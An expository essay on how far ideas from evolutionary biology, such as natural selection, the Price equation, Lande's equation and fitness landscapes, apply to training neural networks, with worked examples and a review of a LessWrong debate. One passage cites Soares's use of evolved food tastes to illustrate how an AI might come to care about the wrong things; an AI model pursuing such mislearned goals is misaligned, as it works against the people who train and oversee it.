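# Do ideas from evolution and theoretical biology apply to neural networks?

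## How natural selection works, how a network is trained, and what is being compared

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that acquire their abilities by training on data. The largest language models contain many billions of adjustable numbers, and their developers only partly understand what those numbers do. To explain how networks learn and behave, researchers have borrowed concepts from biology, including natural selection, ecological niches, critical states and parasitism. Some of these concepts may describe something real in networks, while others may be only convenient words. Perhaps the most familiar comparison is between natural selection and gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all modern networks.

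### Natural selection

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace announced the idea of natural selection in 1858. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives one of Darwin's own examples, in which some wolves in a population have longer legs than others. The longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and so leave more pups, and the pups take after their parents. In the next generation a larger share of the wolves has long legs, and over many generations the trait spreads. The make-up of the population changes, but no individual wolf changes its legs.

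In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents who contribute more than others to future generations tend to have offspring who do so too (heredity). In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

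Lewontin's conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture instead of genes. Selection also does not require scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share still rises. Nor does selection require organisms. Lewontin describes experiments in which the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues kept RNA molecules in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them, and copying errors produced mutants. When the tube also held a substance that interferes with copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the substance was present. Because the theory covers any entities that vary, reproduce and inherit, it makes sense to ask whether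 it covers neural networks.

Fitness is a variant's expected contribution to the next generation, relative to its rivals. In the simplest case, if two variants with fitnesses w₁ and w₂ are in the ratio p : q, their ratio one generation later is w₁p : w₂q. Lewontin gives the example of evening primrose pollen, in which grains with one version of a gene outcompete grains with the other by 2.7 to 1. If nothing opposes it, an advantage of that size cuts the frequency of the losing version tenfold in about 2.3 generations.

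Philosophers have found gaps in the three conditions. One gap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Samir Okasha, matters to anyone applying the conditions elsewhere: the parents that reproduce more must also be the ones whose offspring resemble them. Suppose that long-legged wolves leave more pups on average, and that pups resemble their parents on average. The population may still not change if the wolves with the most pups are the ones whose pups do not resemble them.

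Biologists distinguish the genotype, the information an organism inherits, from the phenotype, the traits that development builds from it. *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* (Dietrich and DiMarco, 2026) traces the terms to the Danish plant physiologist Wilhelm Johannsen, who introduced them in 1909 after breeding experiments with beans. Johannsen saw that a smooth spread of bean lengths in a mixed population could conceal several pure lines, each with its own genotype. Different genotypes can produce the same phenotype, and one genotype can produce different phenotypes. Selection acts on phenotypes, but its effects reach later generations only through what offspring inherit.

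Populations also change through genetic drift, which is random change in the frequency of variants caused by finite population size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* explains it with an urn of coloured balls. A blindfolded person who draws a large sample will get colours in roughly the urn's proportions. A small sample may have quite different proportions, and if each sample sets the proportions for the next draw, they change at random and some colours disappear. Selection corresponds to a person who looks and picks by colour. A colour can take over in the blindfolded case even though nothing about it helped, so the spread of a trait is not by itself evidence that the trait was useful.

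The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the theory's best-known picture, the fitness landscape, in 1932. Genotypes are places on a map, and the height of each place is its fitness. Selection moves a population up to the nearest peak. There may be higher peaks elsewhere, but to reach them the population would have to cross a valley of lower fitness, and selection works against that. Wright's solution relied partly on genetic drift, which can move small local groups off their peak. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, considers the picture influential and deeply flawed. Wright estimated that an accurate map would need about 9,000 dimensions, but he drew it in two. With so many dimensions, there may be ways around a valley that looks impassable in a two-dimensional drawing. The landscape also shifts as environments change, so a species may have to keep adapting just to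 maintain its fitness.

### Training a network

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. The units are called artificial neurons, a borrowing from biology that *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) calls questionable. The weights on the connections, together with offsets called biases, are the network's parameters. Before training, the parameters have random values and the network's output is useless.

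Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter at once, how much the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the list of parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A toy network might have a single parameter and the loss (θ − 3)². At θ = 0 the loss is 9 and the gradient is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves θ to 0.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step moves θ to 1.08. The steps shrink as θ nears 3, because the slope flattens there. Real training does the same with billions of parameters. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient by working backwards from the error at the output.

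Computing the exact gradient would require running the network on all the training data before every step. Engineers instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data and takes a new sample for each step. The word "stochastic" refers to this random sampling (*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, 2026).

Training a language model starts with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is small if the token that actually came next had a high probability. This happens trillions of times in a run. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes attempts at a task, a program or a judge scores them, and the update raises the probability of whatever the model did in the attempts that earned a high reward. In *Dario Amodei — "We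 are near the end of the exponential"*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes objective rewards, such as those for mathematics and code, from more subjective ones that draw on human judgement.

The parameters usually stay fixed while the model is in use, but the model still adapts to the text in its input. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar task, it can often continue the pattern. Researchers call this ability in-context learning.

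### Where the two processes differ

Natural selection changes how common each variant is in a population. A training run adjusts a single list of parameters without copying it or eliminating competing lists, so differential fitness has no obvious counterpart. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) proposes looking for the population inside the network. It treats the random starting weights as an abundant stock of variation and gradient descent as the selective force, which strengthens the patterns of weights that reduce error and weakens the rest.

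Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in where new variation comes from. Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, and selection then favors the ones that do. Gradient descent computes a helpful direction before changing the weights, and the randomness in SGD comes from which data it uses to estimate that direction. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* lists this difference as an objection to counting SGD as a kind of cumulative selection, and gives animal breeding as a biological case in which variation is also not left to chance. The strength of the objection is open to dispute because, under certain assumptions, the two processes follow the same equations.

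Engineers write down the loss that a network is trained to minimize. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) contrasts such explicit objectives with the differential persistence and reproduction that shaped brains. No one specifies a wolf's fitness, for example, which depends on prey, climate, disease and other wolves, and changes when they do.

### Three mappings

Writers who use the analogy disagree about what in AI corresponds to evolution. The comparison so far has been with training, but there are at least three candidates.

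Mapping (a) treats one training run as the counterpart of evolution. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman compares gradient descent to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Pretraining slowly compresses a vast amount of text into parameters, much as evolution slowly compressed the experience of countless ancestors into DNA. A model then adapts quickly within one session, as a person learns quickly within one life. Buckman grants that the fit is imperfect, because large models have more parameters than human DNA has room for, and a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn.

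In mapping (b), evolution corresponds to the search over architectures (the layout of units and connections) and learning rules, and a training run corresponds to learning within a lifetime. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sets out this mapping in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the mental range of a human. His example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The human genome corresponds to the code for training and running the program, a person's lifetime of learning to the training, and an adult's way of thinking and acting to the trained program. The engineers who write the code correspond to evolution.

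A computer can also carry out that search. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, the philosopher Daniel Grimmer describes an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop is one training run and stands for one lifetime, while the outer loop stands for the generations. After each run, the outer loop resets the network and adjusts the network's starting parameters and learning rule to improve the next run.

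Mapping (c) extends beyond a single network. Its population is the AI models that people build, copy, modify and drop, and whoever decides which models to keep does the selecting. *The Selfish Machine* discusses a well-known version by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who holds that competition among corporations and militaries already subjects AI systems to natural selection.

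| Mapping | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of learning within a lifetime | Counterpart of the genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | One training run | In-context learning | The trained parameters |
| (b) | The search over architectures and learning rules | One training run | The code that sets up and runs the training |
| (c) | The building, copying and dropping of models | Left open | Whatever a new model takes over from older ones |

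People who know the field well do not settle on one mapping. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, Patel argued for (b) to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Three gigabytes of DNA cannot specify every connection in a brain, he said, so evolution seems closer to finding the algorithm that learns within a lifetime. Karpathy agreed but also called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot built in, which is close to mapping (a). Patel objected that evolution supplies a way to find knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, because it gives a model facts and also builds the internal machinery for in-context learning. Amodei places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, with no exact counterpart in biology.

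The choice of mapping matters because people use the analogy to draw conclusions about one side from the other, and we need to ask which of those conclusions are valid. For example, people often complain that language models need absurd amounts of text. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens. Grimmer cites a benchmark which estimates that a person learns language from about 100 million words. Under mapping (b), where training corresponds to a lifetime, GPT-3 needed about 3,000 times as much data as a human.

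Under mapping (a), the fair comparison is between a network's training data and the words heard by a person's whole line of ancestors. Grimmer estimates that a chain of parents and children hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have taken in 730 billion words, more than twice as many as GPT-3 was trained on. That estimate is generous because it assumes every word could have affected the genome, and newer models train on trillions of tokens. Still, changing only the mapping closes a gap of three orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about which mapping is right also affects a more important inference, from what evolution made humans want to what training will make an AI want.

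## How to tell a structural parallel from a loose metaphor

An argument from analogy starts with two systems that are alike in some known respects and concludes that they are alike in one more. Philosophers call the better-known system the source and the other the target. Such arguments vary enormously in strength, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives examples of both strong and weak ones. In a strong one, engineers predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. In a weak one, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

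In a structural parallel, each part of a biological law has a measurable counterpart in the network, and the counterparts are related to each other in the same way as the original parts. A loose metaphor is a similarity in wording or overall impression, and it doesn't support inferences from one system to the other.

### What makes an analogy good

Similarities support a conclusion only if they are relevant to it, however many there are. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that line segments of the same length do too, because the shared logical properties have no bearing on whether things gather.

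In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes sorted the features of an analogy into three parts. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. For natural selection and gradient descent, the positive analogy includes the fact that both improve things in small steps. The negative analogy includes the blindness of mutation, which gradient descent does not share.

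In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse emphasized the neutral part of an analogy because it gives scientists something new to look for. *The Technology of Analogical Models* (2022), a case study of how the economist Irving Fisher modelled money, argues that the negative part deserves more attention than Hesse gave it.

Hesse also distinguished formal from material analogies. Two systems are formally analogous if the same formal theory describes both. Ohm's law for a wire and Poiseuille's law for a pipe are an example:

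voltage difference = current × resistance

pressure difference = flow × resistance

A material analogy rests on similarities that people can observe before they have any theory, such as the likeness between an echo and a reflection. Hesse held that a good scientific argument from analogy needs some material analogy. The known similarities must also be causally connected, in the source, to the feature being inferred, and the source and target must have no known essential differences. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, but by Hesse's standard that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved.

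These requirements are probably too strict. Mathematicians argue successfully from formal analogies alone. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted from them that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He did not know of a causal link between those properties and the attraction. Which differences are essential also depends on what one wants to infer.

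The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Structure-Mapping* (1983), distinguishes attributes, which belong to single objects, from relations, which hold between objects. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system infers that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. People also prefer to carry over relations that are connected to one another, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. The attraction between the sun and a planet, their distance and their difference in mass all depend on one another, so a weaker attraction would mean a greater distance. The sun is also hotter than the planets, but temperature plays no part in that system, so nobody infers that the nucleus is hotter than the electrons. A comparison that rests on attributes alone, such as "a sunflower looks like the sun", is a "mere appearance match" and explains very little.

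Surface matches may come to mind more easily than useful ones. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes experiments in which people tended to recall earlier cases by their surface features, although other researchers later disputed the finding.

Systematicity can also mislead. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today, so it matches Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold hinders life, so ancient Mars is the better candidate despite the weaker match.

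The philosopher Paul Bartha starts by asking why the feature occurs in the source. He requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature to be inferred, and no critical difference that would stop the same kind of connection from holding in the target. For example, we know that of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, and we might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha would look at the proof for rectangles. One proof uses the fact that two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The perimeter fixes the sum of the length and width, and the area is their product. The same fact holds for three numbers. A box's surface area fixes the sum of the areas of the three faces that meet at a corner, and the product of those areas is the square of the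 volume, so the proof carries over.

Even a good analogy often shows only that an idea deserves investigation. Darwin wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he relied on the facts that natural selection explained for the rest of his case. Analogies can also guide research for a long time and turn out to be wrong. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light from atoms for the frequency patterns of a vibrating object. Quantum theory eventually explained that light in a different way.

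### Five tests

No one has found a general rule that separates valid analogies from invalid ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that there is one to find. But these accounts suggest five questions to ask about any biological concept that someone applies to neural networks:

1. Does each term in the biological law have a counterpart in the network that someone can measure?
2. Do the preconditions of the law hold in the network?
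3. Does the law predict something about networks that people did not already know?
4. Does it predict better than a simpler model native to machine learning?
5. If an experimenter changes the counterpart, does the outcome change in the way the biology says it should?

The question about counterparts comes from Gentner's relations and Hesse's formal analogies, and the question about preconditions comes from Bartha's ban on critical differences. New predictions come from the neutral analogy. The comparison with a native model is needed because an analogy adds little when a researcher already has a better explanation. Experiments test Hesse's requirement that the relation be causal.

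The questions about counterparts, preconditions and experiments help establish whether a parallel is structural, while the two about prediction help establish whether it is useful. A parallel could be structural even if engineers learn nothing new from it.

### Does the comparison with evolution predict anything?

In October 2023 Nate Soares posted *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, used the evolution of human tastes in food to illustrate how an AI might come to care about the wrong things. In the comments, a user called 1a3orn objected to the example and asked more broadly, "Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?" 1a3orn had yet to see natural selection help anyone predict how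 gradient descent behaves. For instance, natural selection does not distinguish Adam from AdamW, two widely used variants of gradient descent.

Another commenter replied with a list of facts that the comparison does predict. Models sometimes overfit their training data, just as species sometimes adapt to one niche and do badly outside it. A network that trains on task A and then on task B often loses the circuits for A, and a species that moves to a new environment often loses structures that were useful in the old one. Training a network to resist adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool it) usually hurts its general performance, and bacteria that resist an antibiotic lose out to ordinary bacteria when the antibiotic is absent. The list also paired sudden learning in networks with punctuated equilibrium, the pattern in which species change in bursts, but the commenter moved that pair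 to a group of weaker parallels after 1a3orn objected.

1a3orn was not impressed by a list of facts that everyone in the conversation already knew. People can fit an analogy to facts they already know, so a good fit is weak evidence that the analogy can predict new ones. The person who wrote the list answered that some of the parallels might still be sound, and that sound parallels would predict further parallels.

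1a3orn granted that someone who knew nothing about deep learning would do better to compare it with evolution than with a car or a rock, but argued that a little knowledge of deep learning would make the comparison redundant. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, conceded the point about Adam and AdamW but thought that the comparison with natural selection explains how deep learning differs from older methods such as linear regression. In deep learning, he argued, a local search finds most of the solution's structure without an engineer designing it. 1a3orn replied that the two processes produce very different kinds of structure. Current networks tend towards solutions with few sequential steps, whereas a mutation can set off a chain of ten million steps and still persist if the chain uses little of the organism's energy. Another participant doubted that anyone yet knows enough about deep learning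 to do without the comparison.

1a3orn also argued that anyone who wants an analogy should choose the brain. Neuroscience inspired convolutional networks, which process images, and experience replay, in which a system relearns from stored experiences. 1a3orn knew of no comparable advance from thinking about evolution. The list's author thought this was a poor way to compare the two analogies, because studying the brain yields designs, which researchers can publish, while studying evolution yields general facts, which they usually cannot. Someone else pointed out that brains may not use gradients, whereas evolution more or less does. 1a3orn thought that brains probably do something equivalent, and warned that comparing neural networks to brains is often a bad idea too.

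We think 1a3orn was right about the list, though not necessarily about evolution in general. Several of the pairs don't match in detail. An overfitted model does badly on new data of the same kind as its training data, because it has learned accidents of the sample. A specialised species does badly in a different environment, which is more like using a model on data unlike any it trained on. The two kinds of forgetting also have different causes. A species can lose an unused structure because selection no longer removes the mutations that damage it, whereas a network forgets task A because the updates for task B overwrite weights used for task A. The cost of resistance is a better match because it concerns a relation between two quantities, but similar trade-offs are common outside biology, as when armour slows down a tank, so this one does not need evolution to explain it.

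### Learning rate and mutation rate

The remaining pair on the list, learning rate and mutation rate, is precise enough to take through all five tests. The learning rate, η in the formula for gradient descent, sets the size of each step. The mutation rate governs how much new variation enters a population in each generation. According to the list, each has a broad optimum, so a range of intermediate values works well and extreme values do not.

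Both rates are measurable, but they do different jobs. Grimmer derives equations for a population whose genotypes are lists of numbers, spread in a bell curve around an average genotype φ. From generation g to the next, the average and the variance change as follows:

φ_(g+1) = φ_g + σ²_g ∇ log F(φ_g)

σ²_(g+1) = σ²_g + μ²

Here F is fitness, σ² is the variance of the genotypes and μ is the typical size of a mutation. The variance multiplies the gradient in Grimmer's equation, as the learning rate does in gradient descent, so the learning rate's counterpart is the variance rather than the mutation rate. Mutation only adds to the variance. If a population starts as identical clones and μ² is 0.01, the variance is 0.01 after one generation and 0.1 after ten. The population's effective learning rate has then grown tenfold while its mutation rate has stayed the same.

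The preconditions also fail. Grimmer assumes asexual reproduction, mutations of the same typical size in every direction, and a variance small enough that the fitness landscape has a simple shape across the whole population. A single training run has no population, so it has no variance for mutation to add to.

The two optimal rates also exist for different reasons. A very high mutation rate does harm because most mutations that have an effect are damaging, and they can build up faster than selection removes them. A very high learning rate makes gradient descent overshoot the minimum. With the loss (θ − 3)², any learning rate above 1 takes θ further from 3 at every step, even though each step starts in the right direction. Bartha's condition fails here because it requires the same connection to produce the optimum in both biology and training.

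The argument over new predictions was about how the learning rate should change during training. 1a3orn pointed out that engineers usually lower it as training goes on, and that evolution has no such feature as far as 1a3orn knew. The list's author thought someone clever could have predicted the practice from biology, because more complex organisms generally have fewer mutations per nucleotide (a single letter of DNA) and longer generations. By that reasoning, if a network becomes more complex as it trains, its learning rate should fall too. The author then asked whether a falling rate is still best for a model whose complexity stays the same.

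This question is useful because it turns an after-the-fact explanation into a prediction that could fail. If the reason to lower the rate is that complexity grows, a model that never grows more complex should gain nothing from lowering it.

A model with one parameter is enough to check the prediction from biology. Suppose the parameter θ should settle at 3, but each training step uses only a noisy sample x, which is 3 on average, and the loss (θ − x)². With a constant learning rate of 0.1, θ soon gets close to 3 and then keeps jumping around it, with a standard deviation one third as large as that of the samples. With a rate of 0.01, the standard deviation is only about a tenth as large as that of the samples, but θ takes much longer to get close to 3. If the rate at step t is 1/(2t), θ equals the average of all the samples so far, and its error keeps shrinking. The best plan is to start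 with a high rate and lower it, even though the model has a single parameter throughout, so the prediction fails in this case.

The same calculation settles the comparison with a native model. It explains why the rate falls in terms of noise in the samples, gives the size of the remaining error, and implies that larger samples would also reduce that error. The analogy with mutation rates predicts only the direction of the change, and it relies on a reason that the example shows to be unnecessary.

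In the same exchange, Habryka had written that a local search can get stuck unless something raises the step size or the mutation rate. 1a3orn took this to imply that a cyclic learning rate should beat a falling one, which seemed to be false. Another participant cited a proof that a cyclic rate speeds up gradient descent on certain well-behaved functions. However, the proof compares the cyclic rate with a constant one, so it does not answer 1a3orn. It also comes from the mathematics of gradient descent, not from biology.

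Experiments would most clearly separate the learning rate from the mutation rate. Setting the learning rate to zero stops learning at once, but if a biologist could stop all mutation in a mixed population of bacteria, the faster-growing strain would still take over, because selection can act on existing variation. Doubling the learning rate doubles the next step, whereas doubling the mutation rate does not change selection on the existing population and speeds up evolution only as new variation accumulates.

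Genetic variance passes this test, but the mutation rate does not. In Grimmer's equation, halving the variance halves the population's response to selection in the same generation, and setting it to zero stops the response. Halving the learning rate or setting it to zero has the same effect on a gradient descent step.

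## Theory: the equations that natural selection and gradient descent share

Genetic variance acts like a learning rate because of the Price equation, a piece of algebra that George Price published in 1970. The equation holds for any population whose make-up changes, and several of the mathematical links between natural selection and gradient descent start from it.

### The Price equation

Divide a population into types. Type i makes up a share q_i of the population and has a trait value θ_i and a relative fitness w_i, scaled so that average fitness is 1. In the next generation its share is w_i q_i. Its offspring may differ from their parents, so their average trait is θ_i + Δθ_i. The change in the population's mean trait is the new mean minus the old one:

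Δ(mean θ) = Σ w_i q_i (θ_i + Δθ_i) − Σ q_i θ_i

Rearranging the terms gives

Δ(mean θ) = Σ q_i (w_i − 1) θ_i + Σ q_i w_i Δθ_i

Because average fitness is 1, the first sum is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if fitter types tend to have higher trait values. The second sum is an average, written E, of the parent-to-offspring changes, weighted by fitness. This is the Price equation:

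Δ(mean θ) = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Suppose half the population has trait 0 and fitness 0.8, the other half has trait 1 and fitness 1.2, and offspring are identical to their parents. The shares become 0.4 and 0.6, so the mean trait rises by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. The covariance of w and θ is also 0.1, because the average of w × θ is 0.6 and the product of the two averages is 0.5.

If the offspring of the second type instead have an average trait of only 5/6, the new mean is 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, the same as the old mean. The covariance term is still 0.1, but the second term is −0.1 and cancels it. The same thing happens with the long-legged wolves if they leave more pups than other wolves but their pups do not resemble them.

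LaGatta (2022) writes in *The Mathematics of Evolution* that Alan Robertson arrived at the equation's covariance term in 1966, before Price, while working on dairy farming. In 1930, the statistician Ronald Fisher had stated, ambiguously, that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Price used his equation to make sense of this theorem. If the trait in the equation is fitness, the covariance term becomes the variance of fitness. In the example that variance is 0.04, and if each type keeps its fitness, average fitness rises from 1 to 1.04. Price thought biologists had misread the theorem as describing the total change in fitness, when it describes only the part due to selection.

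### Traits that drag each other along

A covariance is a slope times a variance. In the example, fitness rises by 0.4 as the trait goes from 0 to 1, the variance of the trait is 0.25, and their product is again 0.1. With several traits, the variance becomes a table of variances and covariances, the G-matrix, and the slopes become a list, the selection gradient β. The G-matrix counts only heritable variation, because the rest does not reach the offspring. The biologist Russell Lande put the result into its standard form in the 1970s:

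change in mean traits = G × β

In a hypothetical wolf population, leg length and tail length each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Fitness rises with leg length at a slope of 0.1 and does not depend on tail length. Legs then lengthen by 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per generation, and tails lengthen by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, although selection does not act on them. If long tails were slightly harmful, with a slope of −0.05, tails would still lengthen by 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01 per generation, against the direction of selection on them.

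Something similar happens in a neural network. Training on one input also changes the outputs for other inputs, because they all depend on the same parameters. For a small step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the change in the output f for input x is

Δf(x) = −η Σ K(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′)

The sum runs over the training inputs x′. The last factor is how fast the loss rises with the output for x′, so it represents the pressure on that output. K is the neural tangent kernel:

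K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ_k) × (∂f(x′)/∂θ_k)

This sum runs over the parameters θ_k. The kernel is large if the parameters that affect one output also affect the other in the same direction.

A straight line, f(x) = a + bx, is about the simplest model with a kernel. Its parameters are a and b, and its kernel is 1 + x × x′. Suppose a training step meant to raise the output at x = 1 increases both a and b by 0.1. The output rises by 0.2 at 1 and by 0.3 at 2, doesn't change at −1, and falls by 0.2 at −3. These changes are proportional to the kernel values at those points when x′ = 1, which are 2, 3, 0 and −2.

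The correspondence with Lande's equation extends to the covariances between traits. Suppose an organism's traits depend on many genes that vary independently, each with variance σ². For small variations, the covariance of two traits is σ² times the sum, over all genes, of each gene's effect on one trait multiplied by its effect on the other. Replacing genes with parameters and σ² with η gives exactly η × K. Every part of Lande's equation therefore has a measurable counterpart in the network, and the parts are related in the same way, which makes this a structural parallel for a single small step.

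The forum discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* includes another comparison based on the same approximation. If mutation rates are low, evolution roughly picks the best-performing organism available. Similarly, if the parameters move only a short distance, SGD roughly picks the best model among those reachable when the outputs are treated as linear in the parameters. The person who proposed this comparison listed it among the more tenuous ones.

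### Can random mutation follow a gradient?

Lande's equation contains a gradient, but organisms do not calculate one. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) showed how random changes can follow a gradient anyway. The paper's algorithm creates a mutant of a network by adding a small random number to each parameter, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ². If the loss falls or stays the same, the algorithm keeps the mutant. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the mutant with probability e^(−βΔL), where β here sets how strict the selection is. Otherwise it goes back to the parent and tries again.

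To see why this works, take one parameter on a slope g, and consider two equally likely mutations of size e, one downhill and one uphill. The algorithm always accepts the downhill mutation, and accepts the uphill one with a probability of about 1 − βge. The two nearly cancel, but the slight excess of downhill moves leaves an average movement of βge²/2 down the slope. Averaging over mutations of all sizes turns e² into σ², so on average

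θ_new = θ − (βσ²/2) ∇L(θ)

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, but the individual steps are very noisy. With the loss (θ − 3)² at θ = 0, β = 1 and σ = 0.01, the average step is 0.0003 towards the minimum, while a typical mutation is 0.01 in either direction. The steady movement exceeds the accumulated noise only after about a thousand steps. If the algorithm rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average movement still follows the gradient, but its speed no longer depends on the slope's steepness.

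The proof holds exactly only for vanishingly small mutations, so Whitelam and colleagues tested it with finite ones. They trained a network with 90 parameters to reproduce a sine wave. Single runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. A deeper network with 7,489 parameters gave the same result with an average of 100 runs. With larger mutations, the two methods no longer agreed. They computed the loss on all the data at every step, so they matched mutation to gradient descent with added noise, not to SGD.

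The algorithm does not need a population, because it only compares each mutant with its parent. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) accepts the mathematics but considers it useless to evolutionary biologists, because the acceptance rule comes from physics, where β is inverse temperature. Evolution could imitate a falling learning rate only if the environment cooled or the species' mutation rate dropped on schedule.

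A biological population could behave like this algorithm only under demanding conditions. Its fitness landscape would have to stay fixed, and its genome would have to be a constant-length list of continuous numbers. Mutations would have to be tiny and equally likely in every direction. Each mutation would have to spread to the whole population or die out before the next one appeared, and individuals could not exchange genes. The last two conditions are unnecessary if genes eventually mix throughout the population, because each tiny mutation then spreads or dies out according to its own effect on fitness.

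Real populations violate these conditions to different degrees. If mutation favours certain directions, the population still tends to climb, but not by the steepest route. A changing landscape is a bigger problem. The fitness of a flu strain depends on which strains people have already caught, so the strain changes the landscape as it spreads. Training a model against copies of itself may be a better comparison for such cases than ordinary SGD.

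In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023), Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic began with the mutational landscape model from population genetics, which John Gillespie and H. Allen Orr developed. It describes a well-adapted species whose environment has just changed. Selection is strong and mutations are rare, so each mutation has time to spread through the population before the next arrives. Kucharavy and colleagues turned this into a simple algorithm that tries N random changes to the parameters, evaluates each one separately and keeps the best. They proved that on a smooth landscape, as N goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero, the chosen step converges to the SGD step for the same sample of data. Intuitively, if you try enough short steps in every direction, the best one will lead straight downhill.

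The number of random tries needed to find a direction close to the gradient is a serious obstacle. In three dimensions, about one random direction in 15 lies within 30 degrees of the gradient. In 100 dimensions, the formula that Kucharavy and colleagues use gives about one in 10³¹, and modern networks have billions of dimensions.

Yet their algorithm learned with only 20 tries per step. They trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using settings copied from SGD, and it reached an accuracy of over 60% after 800 steps. Guessing would give 10%, and SGD can train such networks to about 99%. They suggest that a small population is enough because many different directions lower the loss. The helpful mutations were as far apart in direction as random ones. SGD's updates also varied widely in direction, and the most common angle between two updates was 80 degrees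 when each used a sample of only four images. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the algorithm was not following the same path as SGD. The theorem covers huge populations and tiny steps, and the experiment succeeded outside those conditions.

The same paper also tests more directly whether population genetics can predict something about networks. The researchers trained a network on some of the digits and then added the missing ones, which is like changing a species' environment. They randomly changed the parameters and recorded the effects. About half of the changes helped in an untrained network, and all of them did harm in a fully trained one. When the new digits were added, the mixture of harmful and helpful changes looked like the one Orr's theory predicts for a species at the start of a burst of adaptation. The result for the untrained network is not very surprising,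 since for tiny changes every direction that raises the loss has an opposite that lowers it. The resemblance to Orr's prediction is more interesting, but the evidence for it is a visual comparison of two graphs for one small network.

### One formula for many algorithms

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes a much broader claim. Frank, an evolutionary biologist, writes the change in any set of parameters or traits as

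Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is usually the slope of performance. The metric M is a matrix that stretches or shrinks the movement in different directions. The bias b covers changes that do not come from the current force, and ξ is noise with a mean of zero. For a population, Mf is the covariance term of the Price equation, which is also the right-hand side of Lande's equation, and b is the Price equation's second term.

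| Process | Metric M | Force f | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of the traits | Slopes of fitness on the traits | Changes between parents and offspring |
| Gradient descent | The learning rate, equal in all directions | Downhill slope of the loss | None |
| Newton's method | The inverse of the curvature | Downhill slope of the loss | None |
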